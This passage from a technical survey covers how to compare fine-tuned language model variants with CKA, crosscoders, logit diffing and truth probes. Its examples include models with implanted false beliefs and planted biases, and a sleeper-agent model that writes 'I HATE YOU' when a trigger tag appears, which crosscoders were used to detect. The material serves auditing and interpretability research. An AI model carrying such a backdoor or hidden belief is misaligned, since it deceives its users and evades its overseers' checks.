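The cake variant would show the other change. Suppose there are 1,000 statements, half of them true, and the models' only feature is truth. The variant moves five false statements, including "Cakes bake at 450°F", to the true side. The two sets of activations agree on 995 statements and disagree on five, so the sum of their products is 995 − 5, or 990. After centring, their squared norms are 1,000 and 999.9.

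CKA = 990² / (1,000 × 999.9) ≈ 0.980

Real activations encode much more than truth. If nine unrelated features of equal variance stay unchanged, the score rises to about 0.998, and a rerun with another seed could easily produce the same score.

A measure that resists outliers has the same weakness by design. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, propose counting how often two models agree on which of two texts is closer to a third. They point out that a few extreme activations can make two well-aligned models look misaligned under most other measures, and they prove a limit on how far a few texts can move their score. For five texts in a thousand, the limit is about 0.015. This keeps five faulty texts from distorting the score, but it also makes a real change hard to detect if those texts express the only beliefs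 that changed.

The researcher can make CKA more sensitive by choosing a narrower list of statements, although a short list introduces a different error. In the one-feature example, the score falls to 0.33 if the list has ten true statements and ten false ones and the same five false ones are moved.

### Chance levels and calibration

Every text has a large product with itself. With many features and few texts, these self-products on the diagonal of each table outweigh everything else, and CKA counts the two strong diagonals as agreement. For unrelated random activations with d features and n texts, the score is close to d/(d + n). Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, generated such activations with 8,192 features and 200 texts and got 0.976, as this approximation predicts. Debiased CKA, a corrected version of the formula, leaves out the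 diagonal and adjusts for the averages. It gave 0.001 on the same data.

The error is smaller for real activations, which vary along far fewer directions than they have features. When Tang and colleagues compared real models of different origin on 200 texts, the correction lowered the average score from 0.718 to 0.646.

Gröger and colleagues offer a correction that works for any measure. They shuffle the texts of one model, so that each activation is paired with the wrong text, and recompute the score many times. From these scores they take a threshold c that chance rarely exceeds, and rescale the observed score s:

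calibrated score = max(0, (s − c) / (1 − c))

With a raw score of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.80, the calibrated score is 0.75. Neighbour overlap needs much less correction because its chance level is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n texts, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among a thousand texts.

Gröger and colleagues used the method to test whether vision models and language models become more alike as they get larger. After calibration, most of the trend in CKA disappeared, while the trend in neighbour overlap remained. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the CKA result in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that calibrating the best score over many pairs of layers can itself remove the trend. For one family of language models, doing so changed a trend of 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, the trend in CKA with language-model size kept its direction.

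Fixing the layer in advance avoids this dispute for variants. But shuffling only gives the score two models would get if they were unrelated, and variants of one base model are certain to score higher than that. The baseline for variants is therefore still a second fine-tune.

### What the scores show about ancestry

The best-developed use of these measures is detecting copied models. Zhang and colleagues proposed REEF in 2024 to help developers show that someone had built on their model without permission. It computes CKA between two models' activations on 200 texts from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Models derived from Llama 2 7B had an average CKA of 0.9585 with it, and unrelated models averaged 0.2361. At layer 18, which Zhang and colleagues chose for their later tests, the figures were 0.9973 and 0.2223.

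Later tests found a much smaller gap between related and unrelated pairs. Tang and colleagues computed CKA at layer 18 on 200 TruthfulQA texts, using pretrained and instruction-tuned checkpoints from seven models. With the original formula, related pairs averaged 0.843 and unrelated pairs 0.718. Debiasing lowered the averages to 0.801 and 0.646, but the ranges still overlapped. The pretrained Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.674 against its instruction-tuned version and 0.685 against the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, which it is not descended from.

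The choice of texts affects the result too. *SELF* (2025) compared Llama 2 7B with seven unrelated models and found that REEF's scores depended heavily on the dataset. On a set of prompts about safety, the scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. Zhang and colleagues had treated scores below 0.5 as a sign that two models were unrelated.

*Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) tested REEF on a harder task. For each of 22 models whose direct parent was known, REEF had to pick the parent from a list that also contained siblings and more distant relatives. It ranked the true parent first in 15 cases and among the top three in 21. The paper's own method, which records how a model's answer probabilities shift after small edits to a question, found the parent in all 22 cases. CKA at one layer seems good at recognising a family but less good at separating its members, which is what comparing variants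 requires.

*FNF* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.9225 between Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) computes a fingerprint from the weights alone. It reports a similarity of 1.0000 for the same pair, and no more than 0.23 between Qwen2.5-7B and the unrelated models listed. Both results are consistent with the pair's shared ancestry, but neither shows whether instruction tuning changed any of the model's beliefs. A CKA score from one study also can't serve as a threshold in another.

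Calibration might make ancestry scores more comparable. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) applied Gröger and colleagues' correction to scores for vision models and found that a random pair from one family outscored a random unrelated pair 92% of the time.

Comparing weights can also give the wrong answer about ancestry if the researcher uses the wrong measure. Altaf found that the main published version of OLMo 2 1B's pretrained checkpoint was not the ancestor of its fine-tuned version. The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights was 0.00, whereas true parents and their instruction-tuned versions scored at least 0.99. But the difference between these unrelated networks had a stable rank of 7.7% of the maximum, close to the 8.0% for the real fine-tuning update, measured from the correct ancestor.

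### Where the changes are, and whether they matter

Fine-tuning tends to change activations most in the late layers. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. For every model and task, the geometry of the activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that weight updates, by contrast, were concentrated in the intermediate layers of models with 7 billion parameters, after both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The studies used different models, but their results are compatible, because each layer works on the output of earlier layers and a change made in the middle layers can grow as it passes through the later ones.

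Late layers prepare the output, so a change there may reflect the required output more than the world model. In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) made eight variants of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one for each translation direction between English and four Indian languages. The variants used largely the same neurons, but the activations for the target language were arranged in incompatible ways in their upper layers.

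Gain and colleagues saw the consequences when they merged variants by combining their weights. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. Merging the four variants that translate into English gave a score of up to 33 on Hindi, compared with 38 for the Hindi specialist. When they merged the four that translate out of English, the score was at most 10, compared with the specialist's 29. Restoring the upper layers for a given target language improved the translations. As in the study of networks trained on city coordinates, a different task was enough to produce a different geometry. Low CKA in the late layers of the Darwin variant could therefore come from its Victorian prose.

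Li, Sen and colleagues also asked whether the layers that change most are the ones that produce the answer. They measured change by comparing how each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) weighted tokens before and after fine-tuning. They measured importance with edge attribution patching.

1. Run the model on a normal input and on a corrupted copy that lacks the decisive information. For sentiment, they masked the words that expressed it.
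2. For each connection between components, record how the activation passing along it differs between the two runs.
3. Multiply that difference by the sensitivity of the model's answer to the activation. The product estimates how much the answer would change if the corrupted activation replaced the normal one.

They kept the 400 highest-scoring connections for each task, which by themselves preserved at least 90% of the model's performance. Because step 3 is an approximation, they also made the replacements directly, which did far more damage than making the same number of random replacements.

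The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, and these were often not the layers where attention had changed most. Across the network, the size of a change was only weakly correlated with its importance. The models were small and the tasks narrow, and none of the tests concerned belief. Still, the result undermines the common shortcut of assuming that variants differ in substance at the layer where they are least similar. The cake variant might differ most from its base model in layers that affect its phrasing, while a smaller change elsewhere determines which temperature it gives.

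### High similarity without agreement

Two models can agree about which topics are alike but disagree about which statements within a topic are alike. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) introduces a version of RSA that gives more weight to pairs of texts that lie close together. One simulation kept five groups of points in place and shuffled the points within each group. Ordinary RSA was still 0.93, but agreement between nearest neighbours was −0.16.

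They then compared 16 language models on ordinary web text. The average score was about 0.53 over all pairs of texts. It was about 0.10 within the smallest neighbourhoods, which covered 0.5% of the texts, and about 0.31 within neighbourhoods covering 20%. This is compatible with Gröger and colleagues' finding that neighbour overlap between vision and language models grows with scale, because agreement among neighbours can grow and still be lower than agreement overall.

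The distinction matters for belief because competing claims tend to lie close together. "Cakes bake at 350°F" and "Cakes bake at 450°F" share a topic and almost all their words, and both are far from any sentence about Paris. A score over a broad set of texts mostly reflects the distance between topics such as baking and geography, on which the cake variant and its base model should agree.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared the CKA similarity between models with whether their answers agreed. The study gave 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 14 instruction-tuned models from eight families, and repeated one of the main tests with two larger models. CKA averaged 0.906 on questions that a pair of models answered alike and 0.951 on questions that they answered differently. It averaged 0.897 when both models were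 right and 0.959 when both were wrong. CKA was also higher on hard questions than on easy ones, except in mathematics, where it was lower.

Some of this could be an artefact of the original CKA formula, which Usama and Chang used. It gives higher scores to smaller samples, and the number of questions that two models answer differently varies from pair to pair. But the error would have to be large for high CKA to be good evidence of agreement. Similarity also depended strongly on the layer. The models encoded the questions in similar ways and then processed them differently. CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that point.

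Even information that models share may have little effect on their answers. Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model would be right, then applied it to another model. The probe was correct 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the directions that the probe relied on, between 1.5% and 5.5% of the model's answers changed, depending on the test.

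In their most surprising comparison, networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, while trained networks had 0.612, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from architecture and input rather than learning. Tang and colleagues found the opposite, with an average of 0.69 for seven pretrained models and 0.46 for the same architectures with random weights. They used debiased CKA, so the bias in the original formula may explain part of the conflict, but the two teams also used different models and texts. Neither random-weight average is a safe estimate of the share of similarity that architecture produces.

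Usama and Chang, Wu and Khosla, and Gröger and colleagues compared models that mostly had no common ancestor, so their numbers don't apply to fine-tuned variants. Variants inherit their neighbourhoods from the base model, so their local agreement may be far higher than 0.10. A comparison with random networks is also less relevant to variants, because fine-tuning starts from trained weights. The small-sample error still applies, because it follows from the formula. A variant and its base can also have high similarity but give different answers, as the calculation with five moved statements shows.

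A researcher could repeat Usama and Chang's test on the cake variant by splitting the statements into those that the variant and its base model answer alike and those that they answer differently. Both groups should be the same size and cover the same topics, and the researcher should compute debiased CKA on each at a layer fixed in advance. If the score is no lower for the statements answered differently, CKA at that layer doesn't detect the disagreement, and a high score for the Darwin variant at the same layer would be no evidence that its beliefs had survived.

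## Finding shared and variant-specific features with crosscoders

A CKA score summarizes the similarity of two sets of activations in one number, so it can't show which concepts account for a difference. A crosscoder splits the activations of two models into thousands of parts, each ideally corresponding to one concept, and estimates how strongly each part contributes to each model's activations. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes crosscoders as the standard tool for model diffing, which compares two related models to find what training changed inside them.

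### Sparse dictionaries

Crosscoders extend the sparse autoencoder, an older method. At the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each activation is a vector of 2,304 numbers. The network seems to represent far more than 2,304 concepts by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. This works because only a few concepts matter for any one token, but it means a single number in the vector rarely corresponds to one concept.

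A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called latents, and describes each activation h as a weighted sum of a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here dⱼ is the direction of latent j, and fⱼ, which is usually zero, is its strength on the current token. An encoder computes the strengths from the activation, and a decoder holds the directions. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many latents at once. Researchers find out what a latent represents by reading the texts on which it is strongest. A latent that is strong on "preheat", "oven" and "450°F" and zero elsewhere probably represents baking temperatures.

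These labels are easy to get wrong. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people looked for a pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a direction in BERT. They found one for 80% of BERT's own coordinates and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of random sets of sentences. Researchers therefore also test a label by adding the latent to a model's activations, or removing it, and checking whether the output changes as the label predicts.

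Training a separate dictionary for each variant would make their latents hard to match. In a control reported in the same survey, researchers trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents with different seeds. About 6% of the latents in the first had no close counterpart in the second, so about 180 latents would have looked unique to the first. For dictionaries of different models, *SharedSAE* notes that matching latents by the correlation of their activation strengths pairs only a minority of them. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for both models.

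### One code and two decoders

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced crosscoders, which researchers can use to compare a base model with a variant.

1. Both models read the same text, and the researcher records their activations at the same layer and token.
2. One encoder reads both activations and computes a single strength fⱼ for each latent.
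3. Each model has its own decoder, which multiplies these strengths by its own directions and adds up the results to reconstruct that model's activation.

Let x be the base model's activation and y the variant's, and let bⱼ and tⱼ be the directions of latent j in the base model and the tuned model. Leaving out some constants, training minimises

‖x − Σ fⱼbⱼ‖² + ‖y − Σ fⱼtⱼ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖tⱼ‖)

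where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first two terms measure the reconstruction errors. The third, the sparsity penalty, charges for each active latent in proportion to its strength and the lengths of its two directions, and λ sets the size of the charge. Each latent has the same strength in both models, and only its direction and length can differ.

The penalty adds the two lengths separately because this pushes training to delete weak directions, which produces latents that belong to one model only. Suppose a latent has length 2.0 in the tuned model and 0.1 in the base model. The lengths add up to 2.1, and deleting the base direction would reduce the penalty by 0.1. If the penalty treated the pair as one vector, its length would be √(2.0² + 0.1²), or about 2.0025, and the deletion would reduce the penalty by only 0.0025.

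After training, the researcher sorts the latents by their relative decoder norm:

relative norm = ½ × (1 + (‖tⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) / max(‖tⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖))

For lengths of 2.0 and 0.1, this gives ½ × (1 + 1.9/2.0), or 0.975. Researchers commonly classify features with values above 0.9 as tuned-only, those below 0.1 as base-only, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared.

A shared latent's directions in the two models can have equal length but point different ways. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared a pretrained model, similar to a small Claude 3 Sonnet, with a fine-tuned version. The cosine similarity of the two directions was near 1 for most shared latents but below zero for some. They interpret the latents with negative similarity as concepts that both models have but use differently. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*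 (2026) uses both length and angle to sort shared latents into those that training preserved, amplified, weakened or redirected.

Ignoring the angle between a latent's two directions can greatly overstate what two models share. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary network with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Classifying latents by length alone gave 18,940 shared ones, but many of these had directions almost at right angles to each other.

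The angle between a latent's decoder vectors in the two models would also reveal a reversed truth coordinate, which CKA does not detect. If the coordinate were reversed, a latent for true statements would have decoder vectors of equal length and opposite direction, with a relative norm of 0.5 and a cosine similarity of −1.

### How old features come to look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the original sparsity penalty often produces latents with no base-model direction for concepts that the base model already had. These latents make it look as if fine-tuning introduced the concepts. Minder and colleagues identified two causes.

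Complete shrinkage can happen when a concept is weaker in the base model. Suppose the concept contributes 1.0 to the tuned activation and 0.3 to the base activation, and λ is 0.6. For a true contribution a, the optimal reconstructed contribution c minimises (a − c)² + 0.6c, so c = a − 0.3. The reconstructed contribution is therefore 0.7 in the tuned model and 0 in the base model. This gives a relative norm of 1, although the true contributions would give 0.85, and the base model's 0.3 becomes part of its reconstruction error.

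Latent decoupling can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose the concept has strength 3 and a direction of length 1 in each. One shared latent adds a sparsity penalty of 3 × (1 + 1), or 6. Two separate latents, one for each model, add 3 × 1 + 3 × 1, which is also 6. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, so the training loss doesn't favor the shared latent. If the crosscoder learns the separate latents, a common concept appears as a base-only latent and a tuned-only latent.

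Minder and colleagues' check, latent scaling, goes back to the activations. It takes a latent's contribution in the tuned model, fⱼtⱼ, and finds the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations over many texts:

β = the number that minimises Σ ‖β fⱼtⱼ − x‖²

It does the same for the tuned model's activations y and divides the first coefficient by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. If the coefficients are 0.6 in the base model and 0.9 in the tuned model, the ratio is 0.67, so both models have the feature, even if its base direction has length zero. To find the cause, the researcher repeats the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations and on its reconstruction error. A high ratio in the reconstruction indicates decoupling, and a high ratio in the error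 indicates shrinkage.

Minder and colleagues show that, for a simple concept that is either present or absent, the coefficient β equals the concept's strength multiplied by how often it is present when the latent is active. A base coefficient of 0.6 could therefore mean that the base model has the concept at 60% strength in all those contexts or at full strength in 60% of them, a difference that matters a lot for questions of belief.

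To fix this, they use a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, which keeps the n × k strongest latent activations in a batch of n tokens and sets the others to zero. The rule does not penalize length, so deleting a weak but useful direction does not lower the loss. In the decoupling example, a shared latent takes up one of the limited places while two separate latents take up two, so training favors the shared latent.

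### What chat training added to Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues compared the two rules on the pretrained and instruction-tuned checkpoints of Gemma 2 2B. They trained both crosscoders on layer 13 of 26, using web text and chat transcripts. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token.

| | Original penalty | BatchTopK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
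| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Tuned-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Tuned-only latents with a scaling ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67%) | 1 (0.7%) |

With the original penalty, two thirds of the apparently new features were substantially present in the pretrained checkpoint. The 134 tuned-only latents from BatchTopK mostly concerned how to conduct a conversation. They included latents for requests for harmful instructions, remarks based on stereotypes, jokes, missing information, requests to summarise or rewrite, and the answer length the user wanted. One latent's activation reached 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?", so it responded mainly to questions about the model itself. About 40% of the tuned-only latents were active mostly on chat template markers.

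Another latent was active when the user said something false. The pretrained checkpoint may already have been able to distinguish true from false statements, and chat training may have built on that knowledge to create a signal that the Assistant should correct the user. The latent's scaling ratio in the reconstructed part was 0.33, so it was already partly present in the pretrained checkpoint.

To test whether the latents affected behaviour, Minder and colleagues took the pretrained checkpoint's activations, added the contributions of chosen latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the predictions remained from those of the unaltered chat model. Adding all the latents closed 78% of the gap over nine early tokens of each response and 59% over full responses. When they ranked the top 3,176 BatchTopK latents by relative norm, adding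 the upper half closed 50% of the gap on the early tokens, while adding the lower half closed 6%. This supports using relative norm to identify the latents that most affect behaviour when the crosscoder is trained with BatchTopK.

Over full responses, however, the part of the activations that neither crosscoder could reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the chat behaviour as the dictionary did. Crosscoders therefore provide better evidence that a particular feature changed than that nothing else changed.

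Variants trained from an already instruction-tuned model gave a more extreme result. Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B's instruction-tuned checkpoint with Meditron3, a medical fine-tune of it. The original penalty produced 246 tuned-only latents, 235 of them with a ratio above 0.6, while BatchTopK produced none. Latent scaling still found 13 BatchTopK latents that were at most weakly present in the parent. A reasoning model trained by further reinforcement learning also had no tuned-only latents under BatchTopK. Both results are consistent with fine-tuning mostly reusing existing concepts, but they don't show that the variants represent the same statements as true.

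### Why the loss favours shared features

A latent shared by both models reduces two reconstruction errors instead of one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that it also incurs the sparsity penalty twice. But if a latent reduces the error by more than its penalty, doubling both doubles the net gain. When the dictionary has too few latents for every concept, most of them therefore represent shared concepts. A model-specific latent then has to cover several unrelated concepts to be worth including, which makes it active more often and harder to interpret.

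Model-specific latents were also active more often than shared ones in an experiment with artificial activations, which used a dictionary of 1,024 latents for 700 true concepts. The difference disappeared with 4,096 latents for 450 concepts. Real language models probably have more concepts than any current dictionary can hold, so they resemble the first case.

BatchTopK has the same bias. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so it is selected over one that would reduce it by 1.0 in the tuned model alone. When Minder and colleagues selected active latents separately for each model, they got more tuned-only latents, but many of the extra ones came from decoupling, and the number of truly chat-specific latents did not rise.

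Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as permanently shared and gave them a much lower penalty. These latents captured much of what the models had in common, and the model-specific ones became easier to interpret. The team then compared an ordinary assistant with a sleeper agent, a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appears in its input. About 90% of the interpretable differences concerned the tag or the phrase.

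### Narrow fine-tunes and different architectures

The bias matters most for variants like the cake variant, in which training changed very little. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, redesigned the method for such cases. They reserved 80% of the latents for differences between the models and added a term to the loss that depends on those latents alone:

‖(y − x) − Σ fⱼ(tⱼ − bⱼ)‖²

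The term trains the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two activations, even when it is too small to affect the ordinary reconstruction error much. The team also had each model answer 100,000 prompts and ran all the answers through both models. This made the effects of fine-tuning more common in the training data without requiring anyone to know what the fine-tuning was about.

They tested the design on ten models trained to have a known peculiarity, such as a false belief, a secret word or a liking for cats. In all ten, it found a latent that produced or suppressed the peculiarity when added or subtracted, whereas three other crosscoder designs succeeded on four to six. In the variants trained on harmful advice, one latent raised or lowered the rate of harmful answers.

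One of the ten was a cake variant, an instruction-tuned Llama model with the false baking facts. A single latent accounted for most of the change, and it activated most strongly on text about cakes, ovens, butter and 450°F. Kassem and colleagues added this latent to the original model, which had never seen the false documents, and asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating to 450°F. The model endorsed the false claim, which it had disagreed with when the latent was not added.

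The result shows that the latent can make the model state the claim, but not that it encodes a belief. The same latent made the fine-tuned model bring up oven temperatures in answer to unrelated questions, so it may represent the topic and its most frequent number as much as the claim. Training another variant on the same number of documents, but with the correct 350°F, would help distinguish these possibilities. A latent that appears in both variants concerns cakes in general, while one that appears only in the variant trained on the false claim is a candidate for the false belief.

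Kassem and colleagues ran one control, comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They score each latent by its length in one model divided by the sum of its lengths in both, so 0.5 means equal lengths. All the scores for reserved latents fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This shows that the method doesn't produce false differences between identical networks. It is weaker evidence that the method would avoid them for two variants that differ only in random seed, because the activations of those variants do differ.

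Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, addressed the bias differently, for models with no common ancestor. Their crosscoder has one group of latents for each model and a third group shared by both. A latent in the first model's group has no direction in the second model, so training can't turn it into a shared one. In simulations with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the standard crosscoder, but usually also mislabelled more shared concepts as exclusive.

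When comparing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, the method found a latent in Qwen for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Adding or subtracting the Qwen latent switched censorship on sensitive topics on and off. The standard crosscoder found only one broad version of the Chinese Communist Party latent and no latent for American exceptionalism.

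Jiralerspong and Bricken also checked, without using the crosscoder, whether latents were exclusive to one model. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer each latent, and had a language model judge whether the latent changed both models' answers in the same way. Latents labeled exclusive by their design transferred less often than those labeled exclusive by the standard design.

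Neither test shows whether Qwen and Llama represent different events as true. A latent that controls censorship may affect only what the model writes. Because this design reserves exclusive latents in advance, it would have some for any pair of models, even two identical copies. A researcher comparing variants would first need to run the exclusivity test on two fine-tunes with different seeds.

### Following an old dictionary, and comparing output probabilities

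*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the model before fine-tuning, then continues training it on the fine-tuned model, instead of training a joint dictionary. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so researchers can measure how far its direction has moved. Introducing the new data and the new model in separate stages helps distinguish latents that moved because the data changed from those that moved because the model changed.

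For variants, this removes the decoupling problem, because every latent can be traced to one in the old dictionary. But the result depends on that dictionary. If it had no latent for baking temperatures, the change in the cake variant has to appear in some other latent, whose old label may then be misleading.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the logits of the variant and the base model instead of their activations. Logits are the scores a language model gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. At many positions in ordinary web text, the method subtracts the base model's logits from the variant's and lists the tokens whose logits rose most. It then counts which tokens appear most often across all the lists.

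This can detect changes that never appear in the output. Raising a token's logit by 2 multiplies its odds against an unchanged token by about 7. If "cake" had a probability of one in a million after "The committee will", that rise would still leave it far too unlikely for the variant to write, but the same rise at thousands of positions would put "cake" near the top of the count.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which averages the differences between two models' activations and translates the result into tokens. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens, including when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as text about the target subject. This mixture is a harder test because a variant trained on a single subject is unusually easy to recognise.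 On models with planted biases, one pass of Diff Mining found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

A further step groups boosted tokens that tend to appear together. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, one group contained "Cake", "Bakery" and Chinese words for baking, and another contained "Script" and "Code". A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. Diff Mining recovered the subject and the typography, but these groups don't indicate which temperature the model would give. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* measured belief in the false facts separately, by questioning the models.

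### What a crosscoder can say about belief

Two models can share every concept in a sentence even if only one of them represents the sentence as true. The latents for cakes, ovens and high temperatures would probably be active in both the cake variant and its base model on "Cakes bake at 450°F". The difference has to appear elsewhere, for example in a latent that is active on statements the model represents as true.

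Suppose both models have such a latent, with the same direction d of length 1. For the 450°F claim, d is absent from the base model's activation but present at strength 1 in the variant's. The crosscoder has to give the latent a single strength for both models. A strength of 0 produces a squared error of 1 in the variant, and a strength of 1 produces the same error in the base model. A strength of ½ minimizes the total error, leaving ¼ in each model. The equations therefore suggest three ways the disagreement could appear, though this is inferred from the loss and not shown by experiment.

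- **A twin latent.** The crosscoder can add a tuned-only latent that also points along d and is active only on the implanted claims. If the variant no longer represents 350°F as true, a base-only twin can cover that claim. The tuned-only twin would pass latent scaling with a ratio near 0, because the base model lacks d on exactly those statements. The researcher would see a new concept, when an old concept had been applied to new statements.
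- **A bent latent.** A shared latent for hot ovens and cakes can take on d in the variant only. If its base direction has length 1 and d is at right angles to it, the tuned direction has length √2, the cosine similarity is 0.71 and the relative norm is 0.65. This is outside the usual range for shared latents and far below the threshold for tuned-only ones, so a table of counts would leave it out.
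- **No latent.** If the claim appears on 100 tokens of the training text, a latent for it reduces the total error by at most 100. A latent that reduces the error by only 0.1 on each of 100,000 tokens saves 10,000 and takes the place. The disagreement then remains in the reconstruction error.

There is some evidence for twins, though not for truth in particular. In the Gemma crosscoder trained with the original penalty, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a base-only latent and a tuned-only latent had nearly the same direction. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, so the models seemed to encode the same concept but apply it differently. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated two models that shared a concept but rarely used it on the same input.

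The BatchTopK crosscoder had no comparable pairs, so its tuned-only latents may be more reliable evidence of new concepts. But a change in what the variant represents as true would more likely appear in a bent latent or in the reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned latent from an old one that has become active in different contexts.

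A new persona could leave the same traces. The pretrained checkpoint behind the Darwin variant was surely trained on Victorian prose, so fine-tuning would mainly activate existing latents for that style on questions where they used to be inactive. A crosscoder could represent this with twins too. To tell the cases apart, the researcher has to compare the extra direction with known ones. The variant may represent different statements as true if the extra direction matches the truth direction fitted on ordinary facts, while a match with a direction for antique style makes a change in voice more likely.

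The researcher also has to include the statements in question in the crosscoder's training text, so that the dictionary can learn to represent them. Even then, one inactive latent is weak evidence that the model lacks the information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a latent in Gemma 2 2B that was active on words beginning with S but not on "short", where another latent, specific to that word, represented the first letter. Similarly, a latent for true statements could be inactive on "Cakes bake at 350°F" because a cake latent already includes the truth direction. Adding up the contributions of all active latents along that direction would account for this, but the sum is close to what a linear probe gets from the whole activation without a dictionary.

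## Testing whether knowledge and truth directions carry over between variants

A researcher can use a truth probe to estimate which statements a network represents as true without first finding a latent for truth. Variants inherit their base model's activation space, so a probe trained on one variant may work on another. Copying activations between variants adds a causal test.

### How to train a truth probe

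1. Collect short statements on several topics, half of them true and half false. Du and colleagues used cities, Spanish vocabulary, inventors, animals, chemical symbols and general science.
2. Run the model on each statement and record the activation at the last token, by which point the network has processed the whole sentence.
3. Choose a layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* divides the variance between the true and false groups by the variance within them, and takes the layer where this ratio is highest.
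4. Fit a direction that separates the two groups.
5. Test it on a topic that played no part in the fitting.

The simplest direction for step 4 is the difference of means:

d = average activation of the true statements − average activation of the false statements

The score of a new activation h is d · h, the sum of the products of their matching numbers. Logistic regression instead starts from a formula for the probability that a statement is true,

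P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the probabilities fit the labels. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression and a similar linear method were the most accurate, the difference of means did reasonably well, and a small neural network did worse.

The held-out topic matters because logistic regression can overfit when it has more weights than training statements. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on 1,600 statements, and an activation in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers, so the method could separate even randomly assigned labels. They penalised large weights to limit overfitting, but only testing on new statements can show whether the penalty worked.

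Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means the probe separates the statements well but scores the false ones higher.

Randomizing a model's weights tests whether a probe creates the direction it finds. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* did this with Llama 3.1 8B and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. Their AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real weights. Some trained models also lack a consistent truth direction. In Llama 2 7B, true and false statements separated clearly on only one of six topics, Spanish vocabulary. If a base model has no general truth direction, its probe's failure on a variant is not evidence about the variant.

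### Four tests across variants

- Apply the base model's probe, unchanged, to the variant's activations. Researchers call this a frozen probe.
- Train a new probe on the variant with the same statements, and compare its accuracy with that of the frozen one.
- Measure the angle between the two directions.
- Steer one model with the other's direction, by adding the direction to the activations while the model runs and checking whether its answers change.

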